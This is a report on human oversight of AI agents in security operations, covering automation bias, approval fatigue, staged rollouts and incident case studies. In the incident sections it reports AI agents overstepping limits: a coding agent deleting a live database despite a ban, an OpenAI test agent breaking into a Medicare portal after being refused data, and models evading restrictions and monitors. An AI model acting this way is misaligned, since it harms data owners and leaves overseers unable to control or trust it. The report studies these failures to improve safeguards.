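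The verdicts conflicted outright on seven tickets, and each time the Companion's verdict was malicious while the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Banstola and colleagues count one of the seven as a clear AI error. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a public service that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert's background notes linked to a page about one of these programs. The Companion wrote its report as if that program were on the computer, although its draft also included the result of a search that had found no matching activity on that computer.

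The researchers consider the other six conflicts arguable. Five were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a rule had matched known attack traffic. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts called them harmless. An analyst and an AI tool can agree on the facts of such a case and still give different verdicts, so a SOC has to define whether "harmless" includes a failed attack before it measures agreement.

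The most important row in the table for security is the one for harmless verdicts, all 38 of which analysts accepted. The Companion may have been right every time, but if one of those alerts was a real attack, the analyst missed it too and the ticket appears in the study as an agreement. No independent analyst redid the tickets, a check the researchers suggest as a next step. The study therefore shows that these analysts would overrule a false alarm, but not that they would catch an attack the Companion missed.

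Analysts did catch one fabrication. The Companion flagged a web domain as suspicious that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst asked where it had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, and they found no other fabrication when they compared the records. But one case is too few to estimate how often an analyst would ask where a detail came from, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

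An earlier study of a narrower task also supports having the machine do the research while a person makes the judgement. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that summaries written by a model alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work could take less effort and the text became more readable and consistent.

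### What changed when the agent attached screenshots

Analysts rarely used the Companion in its first month. It reported its lookup results as text, which analysts weren't willing to accept even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. On 28 May the Companion began to attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, as analysts always did in their own reports. Analysts used it on 3 tickets in the four weeks before that date and on 105 in the nine weeks after. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four that the researchers counted.

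Banstola and colleagues give a convincing explanation. A language model writes the text and can make up a search result, so a careful analyst has to run the search again. Separate software takes the screenshot from the original source, and a text-only model can't forge it. An analyst can check the screenshot in seconds and attach it to the report. On 95 of the 105 later tickets, the analyst did this with at least some of the screenshots.

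The size of the effect is less certain, because 3 tickets are a poor baseline and other things changed over the same period. Analysts got used to the tool, and some wrote their own instructions for the order of its searches and the layout of its report. Drafts that followed an analyst's own instructions had a median overlap of 98.2% with the final report, compared with 69.8% for drafts that followed the original instructions. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch overlapped with the draft by about 50%, since both described the same incident.

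A screenshot also proves only that the lookup was real. In the case of the password-stealing program, a genuine screenshot of the page about that program would have made a wrong report look better supported. A screenshot can't show a search that the agent should have made but didn't. The field study shows that quick evidence gets analysts to use a tool, but not that it helps them find the tool's errors.

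### How much time the agent saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time on each ticket. Before the trial, one analyst estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. With the Companion, their median was 7.6 minutes. Another had estimated 10 to 20 minutes and had a median of 9.9. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes, much longer than the 8 minutes they had estimated for a routine ticket, though within the range for a complex one. This analyst still reported saving ten minutes on each ticket.

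The measured times include every interruption, so the real saving could be larger than estimated. But the baseline comes from analysts' memories, and nobody timed them working without the Companion. Analysts also chose which tickets to bring to it and may have picked the ones it handled well. The researchers who estimated the saving had built the tool, so they had a reason to want it to succeed, although they based most of their analysis on stored records, which are hard to skew.

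A commercial SOC might get different results. In this one, only experienced analysts could use the agent, and they did so at their own risk because management had not officially approved it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the analysts more careful, and that trust could change once an employer endorses such a tool. Towards the end, one analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This may be a sign that the tool was successful, or that over-reliance was beginning if the analyst had stopped reading the evidence.

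### Why practitioners fear over-reliance

Practitioners in almost all the interviews by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the highest of the five risks discussed, above invented facts and leaked data. They feared it because an analyst who trusts a wrong "harmless" verdict leaves an attacker in the network. A few admitted they didn't always verify the model's output.

They mostly blamed human factors for missed mistakes. Junior analysts know too little to question a suggestion, and senior ones get out of practice at checking when the tool is usually right. Tired analysts under time pressure accept the model's answer as a shortcut. A wrong explanation can also be fluent and logical. Analysts may feel less personally responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

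The practitioners thought a language model was most useful to junior staff, but some also argued that only experts can reliably spot its mistakes. If both are true, the people who gain most from the tool are the least able to supervise it. The university SOC avoided this problem by giving the Companion only to experienced analysts, but that is less attractive to a company that bought its tool because it can't hire enough of them. One analyst also worried about the longer term, expecting SOCs to produce a generation of staff who can't work without AI.

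The interviews also give a reason to be sceptical when a SOC says that a person checks everything, because practitioners recommended many safeguards that they didn't use. Almost all of them mentioned retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, as a way to reduce invented facts, but only one had used it. Almost all agreed that hosting models on the company's own premises would easily deal with data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported that their SOC used commercial cloud services. A security chief said that employees forwarded work data to their private email so they could paste it into ChatGPT. Everyone endorses human review too, and it is harder to audit whether people do it than where a model is hosted.

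### What experiments on automation bias have found

Researchers have studied automation bias for longer in other kinds of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who use automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks sometimes overlook problems the system fails to flag, and sometimes act on its incorrect advice. There is also evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. Its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result.

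Both errors have equivalents in a SOC. An analyst can overlook a problem because the tool closed the alert instead of flagging it, or act on bad advice by approving a lock on an innocent employee's account.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. This held both for people at the US Military Academy at West Point and for the general public. The rate of automation bias, defined as following incorrect advice, was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These results suggest that people may at first trust a new AI tool in a SOC too little, as happened with the Companion before it had screenshots.

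The result is only partly reassuring. The experiment tested what people do with wrong advice, but not what they do when the system fails to mention a problem, which is the error SOC practitioners fear most. Participants were also new to the system, so they had no time to develop the habit of trusting it, as analysts might after a year of night shifts with a tool that is nearly always right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on national security decisions that measured how often people changed their answer after receiving advice. People who had been more accurate in practice rounds changed their answers less often, while those with more background in AI changed theirs more often, although this effect weakened as their background grew. Changing an answer is not an error if the advice is right, so the experiment doesn't show that skilled people made better use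 of the AI. It does suggest that a short course on language models won't make an analyst appropriately sceptical, and that skill at the task matters more.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) uses a design that buyers of other security tools could copy. The researchers assigned 167 analysts to three groups, and each analyst triaged 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, with no AI. A second group of 56 saw them sorted by an AI agent's verdicts, and could also see each verdict, a brief reason for it and information about the agent's accuracy. The other 59 saw the emails in the same sorted order but without any mention of AI. Any difference between the two sorted groups comes from reading what the AI concluded. A trial that only compared analysts with and without AI could not have separated this effect from the benefit of a well-ordered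 queue.

The trial also illustrates how a product's design can prevent people from catching its mistakes. The agent had a precision and a recall of 0.8, so 8 in 10 of the emails it judged malicious were malicious, and it found 8 in 10 of the malicious emails. Analysts in the trial saw every email, so they could correct both kinds of error. In normal use, the product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only the rest. If its recall were the same there, 2 in 10 malicious emails would never reach a reviewer. A vendor could truthfully say that a person reviews every email the product flags, but only a check of closed cases would find the malicious emails it missed.

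*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* notes that few studies measure how confidence scores and similar signals affect an analyst's decision to escalate, particularly where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. A SOC that adds a confidence score to its alerts therefore has little evidence to predict the effect, and would do well to record how the score changes its analysts' escalation decisions.

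### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many permission requests that they stop reading them. It is hard to detect from ordinary records because careless and careful reviewers can have similar approval rates. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a week and two of them are wrong. An analyst who approves everything without looking is right on 98 of them and has an approval rate of 100%, while a careful analyst who catches both errors has a rate of 98%. In a week with no errors, their rates are identical.

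A high approval rate may therefore mean that the agent is good, that the analyst has stopped checking, or both. The problem gets worse as the tool improves. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the same analyst sees a wrong one about every ten weeks, and in between they learn to see reading the evidence as a waste of time. The SOC manager who described how a skipped check becomes a habit was worried about a tool that works well.

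Fatigue also weakens the case for promoting a tool. Approving 150 account locks in a row shows an error rate below 2% only if the analysts would have refused any wrong lock. If they catch only half of the wrong locks, the true rate could be as high as 4%.

Security teams can partly test whether analysts read the evidence before approving a request by recording how long each approval takes. An analyst who approves a server shutdown four seconds after opening the request can't have read the evidence. A slow approval is less conclusive, since the analyst may have been doing something else.

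### The objection that people are too slow

Some critics think it is a mistake to have humans approve an agent's actions. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a director of threat management in the aerospace and defence industry, calls the human in the loop a "dangerous fallacy" for fast-moving agents. He argues that a reviewer can't audit the reasoning of an agent that processes thousands of data points a second, and so becomes a rubber stamp who adds delay and a false sense of security. In his view, a company's strategy has already failed if it relies on a person to spot a 0.05 mm deviation in an agent's 10,000-line log. Tidwell would have people stay on the loop, where they audit the agent's rules and guardrails rather than individual transactions.

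He offers no data, but part of his argument is clear without it. Nobody can read 10,000 lines for every decision, so a SOC that assumes its analysts do has no working guardrail. The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) also shows that reviewing every alert slows the response. It took an AI model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day test and compared ways of responding. When a person reviewed every alert, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes. When the system automatically isolated a machine or account at a confidence of 0.8 or more, closed the alerts it judged harmless and sent the rest to a person, the median was 8.9 minutes, and reviews fell from 76 a day to 6.

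The faster policy contained only 17 of the 73 attacks, though, compared with 32 under full human review, partly because the model closed real attacks as harmless. The two medians also exaggerate the difference in speed, because each covers only the attacks that the policy contained. The automatic policy was ahead in the early minutes, but by 28.7 minutes, the median under full human review, the reviewers had contained about 16 attacks, nearly as many as the automatic policy ever did.

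Automatic containment also made mistakes. It took 16 actions a day, and 2 of them hit harmless activity, such as cutting off an engineer in the middle of an incident. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.95 still left 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14. The researchers conclude that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake does little damage. Since this was a simulation with assumed review delays, the ranking of the policies is more useful than the exact minutes.

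Reviewing every alert can reduce the number of attacks a security team catches, even when analysts have enough time to do it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which analysts check alerts from an AI system that flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. When analysts have time to review only 12% of the alerts, 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events still lead to action. When they review every alert, those figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. Detection falls because reviewers who can only approve or reject alerts can't add attacks the system missed, and the model assumes they recognise only 90% of the real attacks it flagged (90% of 98.4% is roughly 88.5%).

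The best reply to Tidwell is to ask for approval less often, only for a list of serious actions. An agent may run thousands of searches an hour, but it seldom needs to shut down a server. The simulated system took 16 actions a day, or one every 90 minutes, and only some of those would need approval. An analyst has time to check properly whether the evidence justifies a shutdown, and doesn't have to audit the agent's reasoning at machine speed.

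Tidwell's own proposals include human approval. He would have a supervisor confirm the agent's authority whenever it attempts something outside its usual pattern, and an early stage of his rollout requires explicit human approval for every recommendation. He disagrees with supporters of human approval mostly about which actions should wait for it. But checking unusual actions is a weaker safeguard than checking a fixed list of actions, because an attacker who controls the agent can try to make a harmful action look routine.

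Requiring approval for a few serious actions doesn't protect against harm that builds up in small steps. An agent that wrongly closes one alert a day never makes a request serious enough to reach an approver. For this kind of harm, Tidwell is right that people should examine the system as a whole, by sampling its closed alerts and testing its limits.

### Giving reviewers a better chance

A SOC can make analysts more likely to notice errors by changing how it asks for their approval. The remedy with the most support from a working SOC is to show evidence that analysts can verify quickly. But screenshots led analysts to use the tool and may not have made them better at catching its mistakes. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that investigation tools present evidence ahead of recommendations. However, practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that source citations aren't always reliable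 and that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An analyst who records a verdict before opening the AI's draft can't simply adopt the AI's verdict. Singh and colleagues review research which found that delaying the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance, but may also lead people to rely on it too little. The analyst also has to investigate by hand, which uses up most of the time the tool would have saved.

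Having analysts judge a sample of tickets without the tool would take little extra time. The fastest of the three heavy users at the university saved about 7.4 minutes a ticket, based on their own estimate of the manual time. If that analyst judged one ticket in ten unaided, the average saving would fall to about 6.7 minutes. The SOC would get a steady supply of independent verdicts to compare with the tool's, as in shadow mode, and the analyst would stay in practice.

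The SOC can count how often analysts change their initial triage judgement after reading the AI's explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) includes this measure in its comparison of four styles of explanation in a security assistant. The SOC also needs to record whether the judgements before and after each change were right, because an explanation that corrects ten wrong verdicts and turns ten right ones wrong produces 20 changes and no improvement.

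#### Planting wrong recommendations

Planted errors measure how often analysts catch an agent's mistakes, which approval rates don't show. A tester puts a false recommendation into the approval queue, such as a request to lock an account because of a login that belongs to somebody else, and sees whether the analyst refuses it. This tests the reviewer, unlike a planted attack, which tests the agent. With 20 planted errors in a month, a team that catches 95% will miss one on average, and a team that catches 70% will miss six. At eight minutes each, the 20 reviews take less than three hours.

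Planting false requests may also improve checking, since an analyst who expects one occasionally has a reason to read every request. This is plausible, but a SOC should test it by comparing results from before and after planting starts. The planted requests must resemble real errors, including subtle ones, or analysts will learn to recognise them and go on approving everything else. The system must also block any planted action that someone approves. If managers use the scores to punish individuals, analysts will protect themselves by refusing good requests.

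#### Limiting the reviewer's workload

None of this helps an analyst who has no time to read. In the simulation, full human review required 76 reviews a day. At 9.9 minutes each, the median time for one of the university analysts with AI help, those reviews would take about 12 and a half hours. To finish them in an eight-hour shift, one analyst would have to do each in just over six minutes, without a break, and would soon start taking shortcuts.

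A SOC can use its own measured review times to limit how many requests each analyst handles per shift. If a proper review takes ten minutes and analysts spend half of an eight-hour shift on approvals, each can handle 24. The 25th request should go to a colleague, or the agent should take the smaller step that the system's owner approved in advance. If analysts reach the limit every day, the SOC needs more reviewers or an agent that asks for fewer approvals. The SOC can reasonably stop requiring approval for routine actions that the tool has a good record on, as long as it makes that decision openly. Otherwise tired analysts will start approving those requests without reading them.

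## What do recent failures show about staging and escalation?

Attentive reviewers can't help much if a tool has more access than they think or if news of a failure goes to an inbox nobody is watching, and both happened in 2026. A failure in 2024 shows what can go wrong when a security company releases an update to all its customers at once. Four questions help compare the cases: what the system was allowed to do, who noticed the failure and when, how long the news took to reach someone who could act, and what changed afterwards.

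Nobody publishes a count of successful deployments, so a few failures can't show how often staging works or how much risk it removes. Most accounts of these failures also come from a company involved, which chose what to disclose. The cases are more useful for seeing which safeguard was missing and whether a staged rollout would have supplied it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside a computer's operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure is relevant to AI tools, even though the fault was not in Falcon's AI models, because a SOC can change an agent's prompt or rules as quickly as CrowdStrike changed its detection content.

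CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these safeguards did not cover content updates, the files that define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for. CrowdStrike sent these updates out quickly to keep up with attackers, without a staged rollout, and choosing an older version of the program gave customers no control over them.

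CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection, which had 21 input fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first updates, the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never looked for a value there. One of the 19 July updates required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. An automatic check should have stopped the update, but it was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

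CrowdStrike had trusted the new file partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Those updates were no evidence about the 21st field because none of them had used it. A SOC can make the same mistake if it gives an agent a new permission because the agent has handled hundreds of alerts correctly, when none of those alerts required that permission.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached an average of about 100,000 of the affected machines per minute. Withdrawing it did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed, which would still have been a serious failure but a hundred times smaller.

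Staging would have done little harm here, since the update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, not to block an attack in progress. For an urgent block, a company might shorten the wait between groups of machines to a few minutes, but it should still start with a small group, because a crash on start-up shows within minutes.

Afterwards CrowdStrike added the missing technical checks and hired two outside firms to review the code. It also began releasing content to larger and larger groups of machines, waiting after each release, and gave customers control over when and where they receive it. Staged release was one of six findings in the company's own analysis, and the only one that would have limited the damage from a fault nobody had foreseen.

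### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives that date. Some other reports give "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the product. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. When the agent had a problem with its credentials, it used access that was not meant for the task and deleted the company's live database and backups. The deletion took 9 seconds, according to a post by Crane quoted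 in a report held by the AI Incident Database.

This agent was nominally at an early stage, with a test environment and a ban on dangerous commands, but it could delete the company's most important data without asking anyone. Most SOCs wouldn't allow that much even at the last stage. An early stage therefore doesn't restrict an agent that can reach more powerful credentials. For example, if a SOC runs a triage agent in shadow mode on a server where an engineer once saved an administrator's password, the agent could use that password to lock every account in the company.

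A person on the loop could not have helped, since nobody can read, understand and stop a command in nine seconds. A technical block on deletion until a person approved it would have protected the data, and so would a backup outside the agent's access. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* also treats the model's bad decision as less important than broad access, weak approval gates and the design of the backups.

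The deletion disrupted PocketOS and its customers for 30 hours, according to another report in the AI Incident Database (2026). Some rental companies reportedly lost access to reservations and customer records. Railway, the company that hosted the database, later told Business Insider that it had recovered the data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post on X, which had 4.5 million views. ChatAI is a minor outlet, but if it is right, he learned of the deletion through social media. A customer whose post drew less attention might have waited much longer. A company that depends on an outside host should have an emergency contact there and test that somebody answers.

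Nearly all the details come from Crane, who blamed Cursor and Railway and had an obvious interest in doing so. He also asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The deletion and the access that allowed it are better established, and they are enough to identify the missing safeguards.

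### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines and could reach the open internet. After an Australian agency refused it some data, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and copied non-public files. The data were aggregated, and the government believes no personal information was exposed, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

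Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The case is therefore better documented than the other two, at least on the government's side. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
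|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the report is valid | 87 |
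| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The prime minister's office learned of the incident after 92 days. Nobody noticed it for the first 54 days, OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before telling the agency, and the news took another nine days to get from the agency to the office. Fixing the inbox, which received much of the attention, would have saved at most those last nine days.

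OpenAI found the access by reviewing the records of billions of past test and training runs. The portal's owner might never have found it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. A company that runs agents therefore can't count on outsiders to report the damage its agents do.

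Kwon gave two reasons for the 29 days of silence and the choice of address: OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone, and its staff saw the matter as a technical one for their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A two-line warning on 12 August would have let Services Australia secure the portal and save its logs while OpenAI continued to investigate, although the wish for certainty is understandable because a false report wastes the recipient's time and embarrasses the sender. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had a week left to save them when the email arrived, and three days when its staff began to check the report. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform even with partial information".

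The email's wording probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", a term that also covers flaws nobody has exploited, and sent the email to an address that routinely receives such reports. Services Australia had a security team on duty around the clock, but it checked this inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. Anyone reporting an actual intrusion should say so in the subject line, phone a named person, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt. Escalations inside a SOC need the same confirmation.

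More cautious stages would have helped only if they had restricted what the agent could read. Read-only permission is usually the safest kind, but it would not have prevented this harm, which came from reading. A list of approved websites would have kept the agent away from the portal, and live monitoring could have shortened the 54 days.

OpenAI has since added the monitoring, and an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, although the alarm evidently did not prevent the intrusion. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations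 worldwide of incidents with its agents, and the review was costing over US$500,000 a day. Few companies could afford to reconstruct their agents' past behaviour on that scale, which is a good reason to monitor it from the start.

Until now, AI companies have decided for themselves whether to report such incidents. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia plans to pass legislation in 2027 to make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The announcement did not set a deadline for reports or define when a model counts as out of control, Infobae notes. The deadline matters most, because a company allowed to finish its own investigation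 before reporting could take as long as OpenAI did.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own systems back a stage

AI labs also promote and demote their own systems, and two of them described this in unusual detail in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company withdrew a model from its own staff. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and OpenAI had given it to a limited number of employees under monitoring. It then behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case it got around a restriction and published results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel.

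OpenAI removed the post quickly, but outsiders had already read it and used the results in their own work. Similarly, if a SOC's agent emails a customer's data to the wrong supplier, deleting the sent message won't get the data back. An action that sends information outside the company therefore belongs on the approval list, even when it looks easy to reverse.

After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can do harm even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access when the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions.

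A SOC could sensibly follow the same order after a demotion. The replay is harder to judge as evidence that the model was ready, because OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor the share that the monitor caught, and it built the replay from failures it already knew about. OpenAI rated every action that the monitor missed as low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. A SOC should rate such a near miss by what the command would have done, since the next one may not time out.

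On 20 July, OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This was a month after its other agent had opened the Medicare files and about three weeks before OpenAI learned of it. The Medicare case doesn't contradict the report, because the two systems had different monitoring, but it shows that a company can report only the failures it has looked for.

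On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company stopped in response and what it restarted. Anthropic halted outside organisations' security tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused the riskier environments in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards.

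By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted both kinds of security test under new conditions. A live monitor now blocks attempts to leave the internal test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must commit to similar monitoring. Most training had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review. Anthropic therefore restored each activity when the safeguards for that activity were ready, much as a SOC can restore permissions one task at a time. It did not publish a numerical threshold for any of these decisions either.

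An earlier pause at Anthropic shows how a review process can fail when it is overloaded. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automatic monitors flagged faulty ones, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back only after repairs. The freeze addressed the cause of the overload by stopping new work until the reviewers had caught up. Security analysts with too many alerts face a similar problem.

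Both companies wrote these accounts themselves. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that OpenAI had already published METR's review of a separate incident. Such outside reviews are more useful than another company post, particularly for judging whether a restart came too early.

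### When the test environment isn't isolated

Staged rollouts start with offline tests because mistakes there are supposed to do no harm, but that assumption was wrong in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. An outside tester had set up the environment, and a configuration error left it connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and may have explained away signs that the systems they reached were real.

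More stages or stricter promotion rules would not have limited this failure, because it happened before any promotion. The belief that the environment was sealed also weakened the other safeguards. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' security restrictions to measure their full abilities, and it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. It concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

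The same thing could happen in a SOC's first stage. Suppose engineers test an agent on the São Paulo login, which is now two years old, but the test setup still holds a working password for the identity system. The agent correctly finds the login suspicious and locks the Hamburg employee out of her account today. She calls the help desk, where nobody knows that a test is running.

Anthropic's new rules for testers also suit enterprise security. Before every test, someone should confirm that the environment is sealed, for instance by checking that an attempt to reach a live system fails. Test credentials should work only on test systems, so that connecting to the wrong system does no damage. Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, the agent may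 conclude that the limit doesn't apply or that the system in front of it isn't real.

Testers should also check that each task can be completed, because an agent that can't finish a task often looks for another way to do it. For example, in a test on old alerts, the mail log needed to resolve a case may no longer exist. The agent might then search for the answer in systems that nobody meant to include in the test.

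The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on live systems during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so checking that the test environment was isolated would not have prevented the incident. When a test needs a real connection, the tester has to treat it as live work, with a list of permitted targets and a monitor that can end the run. For a SOC, this applies from shadow mode, when the agent first reads live data.

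## Should AI meet the same standard as human staff, and who answers for its mistakes?

A SOC already has rules for its human staff. It checks a new analyst's background, gives her a login, has a senior colleague read her first cases, and can dismiss her if she proves careless. Many of these rules also suit an AI agent that takes over some of her work. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn in joint guidance that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents. A company has to work out which rules apply to agents before it can decide how many mistakes to tolerate from an agent and who answers for them.

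### Where the "junior analyst" comparison helps and where it fails

Ankit Gupta and Shilpi Mittal, the engineers behind the "no gate, no action" policy, advise security teams to treat AI as a "junior analyst". American Banker relayed this advice to banks, though Gupta works for a car lender and Mittal for a food company. The two engineers find that AI drafts and summarises well but is "dangerous when it guesses or acts without constraints". In their pilots, the average time to detect a threat fell by 36% and the time to respond by 22%. Gupta credits these gains to documentation and evidence-gathering, not to autonomous response. The engineers reported these figures themselves and did not describe a comparison group.

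| | New analyst | New AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | References, interviews, background check | Tests, plus checks on the vendor and on third-party components |
| Identity | One person with one login | Needs its own identity, but can run as many copies |
| Access | Grows with her role | Should stay at the minimum for each task |
| Probation | Months of reviewed cases | Shadow mode and advice, with a fresh review after each change of model |
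| Supervision | A senior colleague can follow most of her work | Acts faster than anyone can read, so people rely on samples, alarms and approvals |
| Error rate | Varies with skill, fatigue and workload | Easier to test, but every copy can make the same mistake |
| Explanation | Can answer questions, though her memory may be faulty | Writes fluent reasons that may not be the real cause |
| Correction | Learns from feedback, one person at a time | One new instruction reaches every copy and may cause new errors |
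| Dismissal | Takes notice and procedure | Takes minutes, and the old version can return |
| Legal duty | Has a contract and duties of her own | Has none, so they fall on people and companies |

Comparing AI with human staff is most useful for setting permissions. A sensible manager would not let a new analyst shut down the payment server alone on her first night, however good her references, and an AI tool with excellent test results calls for the same caution. The comparison also works for identity. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of approved agents, which operators regularly check against those running. Any agent missing from the register is denied access, as a person without a staff pass would be.

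Unlike a junior analyst, some agents can create sub-agents and pass work to them. The agencies therefore want companies to forbid unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Without that record, the SOC might withdraw the triage agent's keys but leave its sub-agents running.

A manager can also guess fairly well what a junior analyst will find difficult. An analyst who has handled phishing emails sensibly for three months will probably ask for help with her first strange login, but an AI tool with an equally good record may give a confident and absurd verdict on it. People can be tricked too, but an attacker who talks one analyst into closing an alert has to start again with the next, while a sentence planted to mislead one copy of a tool may work on every copy.

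In some respects the tool is easier to manage. A SOC can test it on 500 old cases overnight, and if an update makes it worse, engineers can restore the previous version. Gupta also suggests running AI like production software, with continuous tests and version control, which goes well beyond how anyone manages a junior analyst. A SOC should treat the tool as a new hire when granting it permissions and as software when something changes.

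### Judging a tool by what human analysts miss

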